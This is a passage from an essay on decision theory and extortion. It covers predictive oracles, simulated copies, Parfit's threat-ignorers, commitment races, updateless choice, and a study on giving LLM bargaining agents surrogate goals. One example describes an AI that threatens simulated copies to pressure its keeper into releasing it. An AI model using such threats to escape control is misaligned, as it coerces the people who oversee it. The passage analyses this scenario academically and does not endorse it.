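An agent who faces the timer can't dismiss the possibility so easily, because even a slight chance of being the simulation makes CDT favour paying. Neal sets aside the case where the participant only suspects that the predictor uses simulation. If the oracle might instead have relied on ordinary statistics, she should pay when the chance that it ran a conscious simulation is more than one or two in a thousand, depending on how she counts copies. The chance is surely far below that for an extortionist who has never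 predicted anything, but it may well be above it for an oracle that has been right 9,999 times out of 10,000.

### Does the simulation feel anything?

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is false, a simulation might behave exactly like the agent without having any experiences. The agent could then reason that she must be real because she has experiences, and Neal would treat the prediction like one based on categories. Under CDT, she should then refuse to pay for the timer. The simulation would reason the same way and wrongly conclude that it was real.

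How much this matters depends on the threat. Dr. Evil and Dave fear torture, which copies can't suffer if they feel nothing. But a simulation can cause the oracle to start a timer even if the simulation feels nothing. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as she does, even if it is only a prediction in the oracle's mind. That would extend the argument to oracles that run no simulation at all. But she would also have to take seriously the possibility that she has no experiences, which is hard to do while she seems to be having them.

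### Should every copy count equally?

Even if copies are conscious, there is more than one way to count them. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin and is right 75 percent of the time. After heads he fills box B at random, and after tails he simulates the agent and does what the simulation indicates. An agent who accepts *halfing* keeps the probability of tails at one half and splits it equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, so her chance of being the simulation is 1/4. An agent who accepts *thirding* gives equal weight to each individual she might be, one after heads and two after tails, so the chance is 1/3. Both figures are far above 1/1,001, so CDT takes one box or pays for the timer in either case.

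In the forum variant, the choice between thirding and halfing can decide the answer. According to the reply, the simulated beings needn't resemble the keeper and could even belong to another species. Suppose that half of all real keepers refuse, that each refusal creates a million beings, and that everyone answers independently. Among 1,000 real keepers, 500 refuse, so the AI creates 500 million beings, half of whom say yes. On thirding, the keeper's answer is no evidence about whether she is simulated, so EDT gives her no reason to say yes. On halfing, she is almost certainly simulated if she says no, but has only about a one in three chance of being simulated if she says yes. Following EDT could then lead her to release the AI because of beings whose answers have nothing to do with hers.

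It isn't clear that identical copies should count separately. *The Hour I First Believed* suggests that two copies of a consciousness might be a single stream of experience running on two physical systems, which splits only when the copies start to differ. One reader objected that creating an exact replica on the moon would then instantly make the person on Earth half as conscious. Neal raises a similar puzzle about a computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors. It seems strange to say this creates a second person, but it is hard to say how it differs from two computers running the same program. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises the question of whether 100 identical simulations that never interact matter more morally than one. If they don't, a follower of CDT who faces the forum threat can't multiply her concern by a million.

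If every copy counts, whoever makes the most copies has an advantage. Elga admits that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as him, and arranging for any that surrendered to be tortured. When he read the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga says he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race".

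## Step six: choosing a policy before any threat arrives

Dr. Evil's brains in vats could have protected him only if he had installed them before the message came. Timing also matters for threats that involve no duplicates. Once a demand has arrived, an agent can only comply or refuse, but before then she may be able to affect whether anyone threatens her at all.

### Making threats pointless

Thomas Schelling pioneered the study of how people can gain in a conflict by giving up some of their own options. Derek Parfit names an example after him in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Unlocking it might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid getting caught. The man has a drug that will make him temporarily insane. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats no longer influence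 him and that he is unable to call the police, and will probably leave. Parfit says that on any plausible theory of rationality, it would be irrational for the man not to make himself very irrational.

Parfit also asks what would happen if people were "transparent" (unable to deceive one another) and never knowingly did what was worse for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out her threats even when doing so is worse for her. Everyone would believe her, so she could demand the largest share of anything they produced together. She could even enslave the others by threatening to destroy them along with herself. The others could defend themselves by becoming *threat-ignorers*, who never give in to threats even when refusing is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller wouldn't threaten someone she knew to be a threat-ignorer, because she would get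 nothing and then have to carry out a threat that harmed her too.

An agent facing an accurate oracle is transparent in this sense, at least to the oracle. She too might benefit from being disposed to refuse to give in to threats, though actually refusing could be disastrous.

### Does a useful disposition make the act rational?

Parfit imagines sharing a desert island with someone who has a bomb, becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces him to work as a slave. Killing the bomb's owner wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless its owner regularly dials a secret number. Parfit makes himself a threat-ignorer, and his slavery ends. But one day the owner forgets this change and threatens to blow up the island unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and they both die.

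Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to give up the coconut. David Gauthier disagreed, because he thought an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes how Gauthier's position changed under criticism. At first Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, since Parfit had good reason to expect that becoming a threat-ignorer would make his life go better. Later he required the person to have reason to believe, when acting, that acquiring the disposition really had made his life go better. Facing a fatal threat, Parfit would no longer have that reason, so he could rationally hand over the coconut.

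Parfit responds by changing the story so that being a threat-ignorer saved his life some years ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so the revised view still implies that he should refuse and die, even though rescue is minutes away. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be useful at the moment of acting. But he also wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises that one could secretly break, and being trustworthy may no longer be useful once the other person has done their part.

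The robbery raises another difficulty. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Gauthier's view still implies that burning them is rational, which is hard to believe.

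The same dispute arose over nuclear deterrence. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), describes the paradox that it may be right to intend to retaliate but wrong to do it, since retaliation would only inflict further useless harm. Gauthier argues that if forming the intention is rational, acting on it must be too. Lewis rejects this inference. Parfit supports him, arguing that a useful policy depends on the disposition, while the harmful acts that result are only "unwelcome side-effects".

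That distinction is harder to draw when an oracle predicts what the agent will do, not just what she intends. If she would give in at the last moment, the oracle will foresee this and threaten her, so she is protected only if she really would refuse. Parfit can accept this and still say that once the oracle has threatened her by mistake, refusing is irrational because it no longer protects her.

### Gauthier's later test

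In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence. He now asked whether someone who keeps a commitment is better off than if she had never made it. Suppose two farmers' crops ripen a week apart, and the second farmer will help with the first harvest only if the first farmer sincerely assures her of help in return. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so she will lose nothing by breaking her assurance. But even if she keeps it, she is better off than if she had harvested alone, so Gauthier thinks she should keep it.

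Threats usually fail this test. In another example, two neighbours maintain a lane together. When one proposes to stop helping, the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, though he would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane. If his neighbour stops helping anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. When an assurance works, the person who gave it ends up having to keep it, whereas a successful threat never has to be carried out.

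Gauthier allowed for exceptions when a threat belongs to a wider policy. A firm may lose money by retaliating against a particular rival's price cut, but it should still retaliate if having that policy leaves it better off than having no policy of retaliation. But if carrying out a threat would be disastrous for the person who made it, the disaster would outweigh everything she had gained from her policy. Gauthier concluded that a rational person can't sincerely make such a threat. He also suggested that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to people who make them.

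Gauthier doesn't apply his test to an oracle, but doing so gives a definite result. Suppose an oracle mistakenly threatens an agent who has a policy of refusing. Refusing now costs her $1,000,000. Without the policy, she would have paid $1,000 this time and another $1,000 each time an oracle threatened her because it expected her to pay. Refusing therefore passes the test only if the policy spares her more than 999 other payments. If she expects only a few threats in her life, she should pay, and because she can work this out beforehand, she can't sincerely adopt the policy.

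An updateless agent could refuse even if she expected only one threat in her life. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to this kind of reasoning using the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One-boxing is the most profitable policy only from the perspective of someone who doesn't yet know what is in the boxes. Once the agent can see the contents, citing that perspective assumes what the defender of updateless choice has to prove. DiGiovanni grants that it might have been reasonable for her to convince herself beforehand that updateless choice is rational. This is much the same as Parfit's verdict on the threat-ignorer.

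### Three kinds of oracle

Even critics of refusing in the moment can agree that it is sometimes worth becoming a person who refuses. Whether it is depends on which oracles the agent is likely to meet. Suppose there are three kinds, all of which demand a price c and can do a harm H:

- *Unconditional* oracles do the harm whether or not she pays. They make up a share u of all oracles.
- *Stubborn* oracles threaten everyone and punish refusal, whatever they predict. They make up a share s.
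- *Selective* oracles threaten only people who they predict will pay. They make up the rest.

Assume for now that selective oracles never make mistakes, and that unconditional oracles ask everyone for money but do the harm whether or not they are paid. The agent has to choose a policy before she knows which kind she will meet.

| | Cost of a policy of paying | Cost of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
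| Unconditional oracle | H + c | H |
| Stubborn oracle | c | H |
| Selective oracle | c | 0 |
| Average over all oracles | uH + c | uH + sH |

Both averages include uH, so it cancels out. Paying is the better policy only if c is less than sH, which means s must exceed c/H.

Suppose that half of all oracles are unconditional and one in 2,000 is stubborn, so u is 0.5 and s is 0.0005. With a price of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, the expected costs are

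Policy of paying: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

Policy of refusing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.0005 × $1,000,000 = $500,500

Refusing is $500 cheaper. The agent's even chance of losing $1,000,000 under either policy gives her no reason to pay. Paying would be cheaper if s were above 0.001. Selective oracles that sometimes threaten refusers by mistake have the same effect as a few more stubborn oracles.

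The result also depends on which oracles demand money. If unconditional oracles did the harm without demanding anything, a payer would lose her $1,000 only half the time. The expected cost of paying would fall to $500,500, and neither policy would be better.

Although u makes no difference to which policy is cheaper, it matters once a demand arrives. An agent who would refuse never hears from a selective oracle, so any oracle that threatens her must be unconditional or stubborn. The chance that it is stubborn is s/(u + s), or 0.0005/0.5005, just under one in a thousand. Paying $1,000 would save her an expected $999, so she has no reason to abandon her policy even after receiving the demand.

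She would have a reason to pay if fewer oracles were unconditional. If u is 0.1 and s is still 0.0005, refusing is again the better policy by $500. But a refuser who receives a demand has about a 0.5 percent chance of facing a stubborn oracle, and paying would save her an expected $4,975. Parfit would tell her to pay here, while an updateless agent would refuse. A policy of refusing is easier to keep when more oracles do harm regardless.

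The shares needn't stay the same either, because threats cost something to carry out. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice has to spend $500 to destroy Bob's money. A stubborn oracle with the same costs would gain $1,000 from everyone who paid and lose $500 on everyone who refused, so threatening everyone would be profitable only if more than a third of people paid. But one person's refusal hardly affects whether threats are profitable, and she alone is harmed if an oracle punishes her for it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from them but each person would rather leave others to provide them.

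### Extortion and trade

Suppose an oracle is about to flood the agent's land because the water will turn its mill and earn the oracle $800. The land is worth $1,000,000 to her, and the oracle offers to leave it dry for $1,000. The offer is a trade: if she accepts, she is $999,000 better off than if the oracle floods the land, and the oracle is $200 better off. A policy of refusing gives her no protection, because the oracle would have flooded the land anyway if it had predicted that she would refuse.

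Now suppose the oracle has no use for the water and would have to spend $500 to open the floodgates. It threatens to open them only because it expects to be paid. Paying rewards it for the threat, but it would have no reason to threaten someone who would refuse.

Parfit draws a similar line between threats and warnings. When someone says she will do something unless another person complies, Parfit calls this a threat if doing it would be worse for both of them, and a warning if it would be worse only for the other person. Even if nobody knowingly acted against their own interests, the strong could still exploit the weak with warnings. Becoming a threat-ignorer doesn't protect someone against a warning, because whoever gives it loses nothing by carrying it out.

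*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining. In both cases, the two sides negotiate over a payment to avoid an outcome that is bad for both. But trade makes both sides better off than they would have been by default, whereas extortion threatens to make the victim worse off than the default unless she pays. The default could be defined as what the other side would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility.

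The default can be hard to identify. If a child is drowning in a pond and a stranger demands $1,000 to pull her out, his default may be to walk away, so by this definition he is offering a trade. Many people would call it extortion because they think he ought to save her for nothing. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if they would otherwise have walked past, but most people accept such a law because they are better off with it. Whether people call something extortion seems to depend partly on what they think others owe them.

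An oracle can also exploit the definition. If it knows that the agent pays people who would otherwise harm her for their own reasons, it can give itself such a reason by building a mill on her river. Flooding her land is then profitable, so the threat now counts as an offer. She then needs to ask whether the oracle would have built the mill if it had expected her not to pay.

She can choose a policy without settling what counts as extortion. She needs to estimate s, the probability that the oracle would harm someone it was sure wouldn't pay but would spare them if they did. An oracle that floods land to run its mill and one that punishes every refusal out of stubbornness both count toward s. She can look at whether the harm benefits the oracle and how often it has harmed people who had no money to give it. If it spends a lot on harming people and gains nothing from the harm itself, it is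 probably acting in order to be paid. But some oracles may hide their motives, and she loses much more by mistaking a trade for extortion than by mistaking extortion for a trade. If she turns down the mill owner's offer, she loses $999,000 more than she needed to. If she pays an extortionist that would have left a refuser alone, she loses $1,000 and perhaps attracts more threats.

### Races to commit first

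When Parfit makes himself a threat-ignorer on the island, he mentions that the bomb's owner has foolishly not threatened to ignore such a change. If the owner had already committed himself to blowing up the island even if Parfit changed, Parfit would have had to remain a slave. Either man could have gained by committing first.

Suppose an oracle cares only about money, and carrying out its threat would cost it $500. If it hasn't bound itself to punish a refusal, it has no reason to spend the $500 once its victim has refused, so she can safely ignore the threat.

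| | The oracle has committed to punish refusal | The oracle has made no commitment |
|---|---|---|
| She has committed to refuse | She loses $1,000,000 and the oracle loses $500 | Neither loses anything |
| She has made no commitment | She pays the oracle $1,000 | Neither loses anything |

If the oracle sees that she has already committed to refuse, it gains nothing by committing too. If she sees that the oracle committed first, her best response is to pay. If each commits without knowing what the other has done, both get their worst outcome.

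Better prediction doesn't determine who wins. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Two outcomes seem equally natural. The victim could refuse, and the threatener would foresee this and leave her alone, or the threatener could commit to carrying out the threat, and the victim would foresee this and give in. If only one agent can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage, because the better predictor sees the other's commitments and has to respond to them. An agent who can't predict the oracle at all might therefore be in a strong position, as long as the oracle looks at her policy before committing to its own.

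Both sides have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. If the agent tries to work out what the oracle will do, she may conclude that it has already committed, and she will then want to pay. If the oracle expects this, it has more reason to commit. She could avoid the problem by committing to refuse before she thinks about the oracle, but the oracle could also commit to its threat before it thinks about her.

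Whether she should commit to refusing depends on the chance that the oracle has already committed irrevocably. If she commits, her expected loss is that chance multiplied by $1,000,000. If she doesn't, she will probably have to pay $1,000. She should therefore commit only if she is more than 99.9 percent sure that she is first. An oracle that committed before her is a stubborn oracle, so this is the same condition on s as before.

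In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers what would happen if everyone became disposed to ignore threats and to carry out their own. Each person might be better off with both dispositions, whatever other people do. But if everyone had them, threats would be useless, and anyone who foolishly made one would still carry it out. Everyone might then be worse off than if nobody had changed.

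### What updateless choice gives up

An updateless agent acts as she would have chosen to before learning anything about the oracle, so she doesn't have to race to announce a commitment. If her initial beliefs favoured refusing, an oracle can't change her mind by showing that it has committed itself. Oracles that foresee this have less reason to make commitments. The disadvantage is that she may ignore information she badly needs.

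Suppose she chose to refuse because she thought one oracle in 2,000 was stubborn, then learns that one in 100 is. Refusing now has an expected cost of $10,000 from stubborn oracles, compared with $1,000 for paying. If she still keeps to her original policy, she will lose $9,000 more on average because her estimate was wrong.

She could have chosen a more flexible policy of refusing unless she found good evidence that stubborn oracles were common. But then any oracle that could produce such evidence would have a reason to do so, for instance by harming a few people who refused. The more her choice depends on what she learns, the more other agents can influence it by controlling what she learns.

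As its defenders point out, updateless choice doesn't require her to avoid information, because her policy already specifies how to respond to whatever she learns. But she had to choose that policy based on what she believed at the beginning, when she might not have known much about oracles or thought of some of the possibilities. She also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to act on. That decision would depend on what she had learned, so an oracle could influence it too.

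A decision-maker can be updateless about some things and not others. For example, she might revise her policy in response to records made before anyone could have predicted that policy, while ignoring an oracle's claims about how determined it is. This seems sensible, since an oracle can't have produced the old records to influence her. But she still has to judge which evidence is safe to use, and people with different initial beliefs will judge differently. If two updateless agents each start confident that the other will back down, they may both commit to being aggressive and end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

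### Redirecting the threat

Besides giving in or refusing, someone who negotiates through a representative can give that representative a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that diverts threats away from anything she cares about herself. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. An AI agent makes decisions for Bob, and he tells it to care about preventing Alice from burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about preventing the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

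Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal leaves Alice as well off as before, so she has no reason to try to stop Bob from adopting one. Bob also doesn't need to know how likely a threat is or how strong his bargaining position is. But Alice has to believe that his agent cares about burned money, and if it cares equally about both threats, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about adverts, but this might change the outcome if Alice fails to notice the surrogate goal and threatens to run the adverts anyway.

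If stubborn oracles all switched to harmless threats, a policy of refusing would lead to a loss of uH instead of uH + sH. But surrogate goals can't stop unconditional oracles. They also don't help against an oracle that wants to flood someone's land to run its mill, because burning money instead wouldn't power the mill.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they did to ordinary ones. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. They also included a pointless version of each threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, to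 check that the models hadn't started giving in to everything.

They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to both threats in the same way.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, then translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model didn't see the surrogate threat when it chose its response.
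- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and measured how often the model gave in. They compared how the model responded to the surrogate threat with how the original model responded to the ordinary threat. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse.

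A model with a surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting money from fire when nobody is making a threat. To test for this, the researchers used another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning for other reasons. They estimated how much each method changed the probability that it would do so:

| Method | Approximate change in probability |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
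| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects because it leaves the model's response unchanged if it detects no surrogate threat. It worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

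The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far less capable than those available in late 2026. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore had to write prompts that made the responses more varied and told the models not to give in to pointless threats.

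The experiments show that a model can treat the two threats alike, but they included no threatener who could choose between them, so they didn't test whether a real one would switch to the harmless threat. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to hostile adverts by running its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response would be to someone threatening to burn money.

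## What these cases show about decision theories

An agent with a sensible policy of refusing can still lose $1,000,000 to a blackmailer who predicted her wrongly. Whether she chose well depends on what we compare her result with. We could look at what her other options would have brought her in the situation she actually faced. We could also compare the average results of paying and refusing as policies across all the situations that might have arisen, or consider how well a whole population would do if everyone used the same decision theory.

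The first two measures already disagree about the earlier cases:

| | Better act in the situation faced | Policy with the better average | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, 99 percent accuracy | Refuse, by $1,000 | Pay, by $979,000 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Mechanical blackmail, error rate 0.09 percent | Pay, by $999,000 | Refuse, by $100 | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Termite letter | Refuse, by $1,000 | Refuse, by $990 | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

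In every row, CDT matches the first measure and FDT matches the second. This is because the first measure, like CDT, holds fixed whatever the agent can't influence, while the second, like FDT, lets predictions vary with her policy. EDT doesn't consistently match either, but its defenders can propose a third measure, the average result for each option among people who have the same evidence. Among people who receive the termite letter, those who pay lose far less. Each theory does best by a measure that resembles its own formula, so comparing results can't settle the dispute without an independent reason for using one measure.

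### The argument from riches

One-boxers think they have such a reason, because they end up richer than two-boxers. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied for the two-boxers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He had hoped both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be.

To test this, Lewis imagined a predictor who leaves $1,000,000 for people he expects to make whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. The story contradicts itself, because once the predictor has convincingly announced his plan, making that choice is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. A follower of EDT can therefore never know, as a two-boxer can, that the choice she considers irrational is the one that goes with the money. Lewis regretfully concluded that the two sides were at a standoff.

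In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends two-boxers by arguing that wealth is evidence of good choices only if everyone had the same opportunities. In Wells's variant of the problem, an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets much richer, despite leaving $1,000 behind each time. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar if the predictor relies on a brain scan, because people with the right kind of brain get an opportunity that others don't.

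A one-boxer can object that Green would get nothing by taking one box, whereas nearly everybody who takes one box in Newcomb's problem gets the million. Wells can answer that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem would also have got nothing by taking one box, given the scan she had. So they still disagree about whether to hold the prediction fixed. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have. Two-boxers can say they meet this standard because they add $1,000 to whatever the oracle left, but one-boxers have no obvious reason to accept this standard.

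Wells also describes a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT end up poorer. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor foresees which she will do and sets a light:

| | Box contains the cheque | Box contains the invoice |
|---|---|---|
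| Predicted to take it for free | Light on | On or off at random |
| Predicted to pay | On or off at random | Light off |

Suppose the predictor is perfect. If a follower of EDT sees that the light is on, she values paying at $3,000, because it would make the cheque certain, and taking the box for free at about $2,667, because that leaves a one in three chance of the invoice. If the light is off, she values paying at about −$3,667 and taking the box for free at −$4,000, because that would make the invoice certain. So she would pay in either case. She can foresee this, so she gives up $2,000 to choose without seeing the light, and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a game on average, while a follower of CDT, who looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever it shows, gains $1,000.

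This case resembles that of the homeowner who should have someone destroy the termite letter unopened. Wells considers it a sound argument from riches against EDT, because the coin gives everyone the same chances. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) reports Arif Ahmed's objection that the players start with different evidence, since each knows which theory she will use later. Weatherson replies that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects to find a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. So if the objection works, it also undermines the original argument from riches.

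Weatherson adds a game that avoids the objection. A fair coin lands where only the player can see it, and she announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has foreseen her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. If she would say the same thing either way, it learns nothing from her and guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
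| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, EDT recommends "Down", which almost guarantees 44, while "Up" would average 34. But a player who follows EDT always reveals the coin, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. One recent version of CDT recommends "Up" after tails as well, so its followers' answers don't reveal the coin. They sometimes collect the 400, and they average 127.

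If the payoff of 400 were below 60, followers of EDT would end up richer. But that payoff doesn't affect what either theory recommends saying after tails, the only point on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that arguments from riches test which theory it would have been best to adopt originally, and that defenders of EDT can't coherently rely on them. Updateless choice fits such a test most naturally, because it recommends following the policy that it would have been best to adopt originally. Weatherson accepts that its defenders can use the argument, but thinks they face other problems when a reliable predictor has visibly made a mistake.

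### Paying when one could have walked away

Two-boxers can say that they made the best of a bad situation. This is harder to say of someone who loses money in a deal she was free to decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. Any box he buys therefore has only a 25 percent chance of containing the money, and its expected value to him is

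0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Followers of EDT and FDT buy nothing. A follower of CDT treats the boxes' contents as fixed. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one must be full, and he must give at least one of them a 50 percent or better chance of being full. That box seems worth at least 50 cents more than its price, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

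Oesterheld and Conitzer then change the case so that the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects this to cost him 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

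The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, which weakens a reply a causal theorist might make, that a rational buyer would be impossible to predict. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make more than five cents a sale, while CDT still tells the buyer to buy. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 percent more often than it lost. Tossing a coin might protect the buyer, but CDT never requires him to prefer this to picking a box himself. If the seller can see him toss a coin and then empties the boxes, CDT tells him not to toss it.

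One could instead change the theory so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the policy he would have chosen on Monday. This saves him the 20 cents, but he still buys a box if Tuesday's offer is the only one. It also makes his choice in Newcomb's problem depend on trivial details. For example, if he decided whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor examined him, he follows the policy he would have chosen at that earlier point and takes one box. Oesterheld and Conitzer think another change is worth considering, in which the buyer uses several probability estimates and judges each purchase by the least favourable one. He would then buy neither box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

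A causal theorist can also reply that people who decline the offer usually miss a profit too, given what is in the boxes. When the seller expects someone to buy nothing, she puts $3 in each box. The case therefore won't convince anyone who is sure that the contents should be held fixed. But CDT faces a practical problem here that it doesn't face in Newcomb's problem, because sellers profit from finding its followers and making them this offer.

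### Oracles that punish a theory

Followers of any decision theory do badly against an oracle that harms them for following it. Suppose an oracle harms everyone who follows FDT, whatever they choose. Paying wouldn't prevent the harm, so a follower of FDT should refuse, and her loss is not evidence that she chose badly by following FDT. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better because they were offered better options, which doesn't show that CDT is correct.

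To exclude such cases, theorists often compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend on what agents choose and not on the theory that led them to choose it. But there is more than one way to draw the line:

| What the outcome may depend on | Threats this adds to the fair ones |
|---|---|
| Only the act itself | A robber who waits to see whether the victim pays |
| Also a prediction of the act | The oracle's timer; Death in Damascus |
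| Also what the agent would do in situations that may never arise | Mechanical blackmail; XOR blackmail |

The narrowest rule excludes every case in which followers of CDT end up poorer because someone predicted them, and the widest rule includes the cases that make updateless choice look best. A causal theorist can say that the timer punishes a type of person, since the prediction rests on facts about the agent that she can no longer change. A defender of FDT can say that the timer treats everyone alike, because followers of any theory who choose the same way can expect the same prediction. The restriction plainly excludes the dinner, but applying it to the disputed cases requires taking a side.

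Even under the narrowest rule, no theory is unbeatable. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) proves this with a problem in which the agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. To fill the opaque box, someone works out what a decision theory X permits in this same problem. If X permits taking the opaque box, it is left empty. Otherwise, it contains $2,000. The agent knows how both boxes are filled.

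If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty, and someone who always takes the transparent one does at least as well as any follower of X and may do better. Nobody has to predict the agent or know which theory she follows, and everyone finds the same contents. Adding a special rule to X for this problem just produces a new theory that has its own new problem.

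A defender of X can say that X is right to recommend the $1,000, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. Skalse finds this plausible but awkward, because someone who follows another theory and takes the $2,000 surely isn't making a mistake. The right choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows.

Alternatively, perhaps the two agents don't face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways their situations might be equivalent. They are *physically* equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences, *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and *epistemically* equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition. The situations of a follower of X and her rival are physically and experientially equivalent. But if the two know their own theories, their situations aren't epistemically equivalent,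 because they expect to act differently. Requiring epistemic equivalence would rescue X, but it would also rule out comparing a one-boxer with a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem if they can foresee their own choices, since they will have different beliefs about what is in the box.

A version of this argument in mathematical logic shows more precisely what goes wrong. It applies to agents that search for proofs about what each act would bring. A problem is fair, in this sense, if agents who act alike always get the same outcome. Every theory of this kind fails on some fair problem. But for any provably fair problem, adding a finite number of true axioms would let an updateless agent of this kind find the best act. The original agent fails because it can't prove which act leads to which outcome. The strengthened agent then fails on another problem.

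### Problems that an agent could never face

A problem can also be unfair because it describes an agent who couldn't exist. In the smoking case, smokers are more likely than others to have the harmful gene. But if followers of CDT all smoke whether or not they have the gene, the fact that one of them smokes isn't evidence that she has it. A follower of CDT who knows this can't believe that the statistics apply to her. If we tell her that they do, we are giving her false information about herself and then judging her choice.

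Some defenders of updateless choice therefore treat a decision problem as a program into which any decision procedure can be inserted. The program runs the procedure, possibly several times, to get its choices and then produces an outcome. The problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs the program supplies match what happens when that procedure runs in it. A bad result in a miscalibrated problem is usually no objection to the procedure, and the mismatch may even count in its favour. For example, an infallible mechanical blackmailer never writes to someone who would refuse, so how a refuser would respond to a letter is no reason to criticise her.

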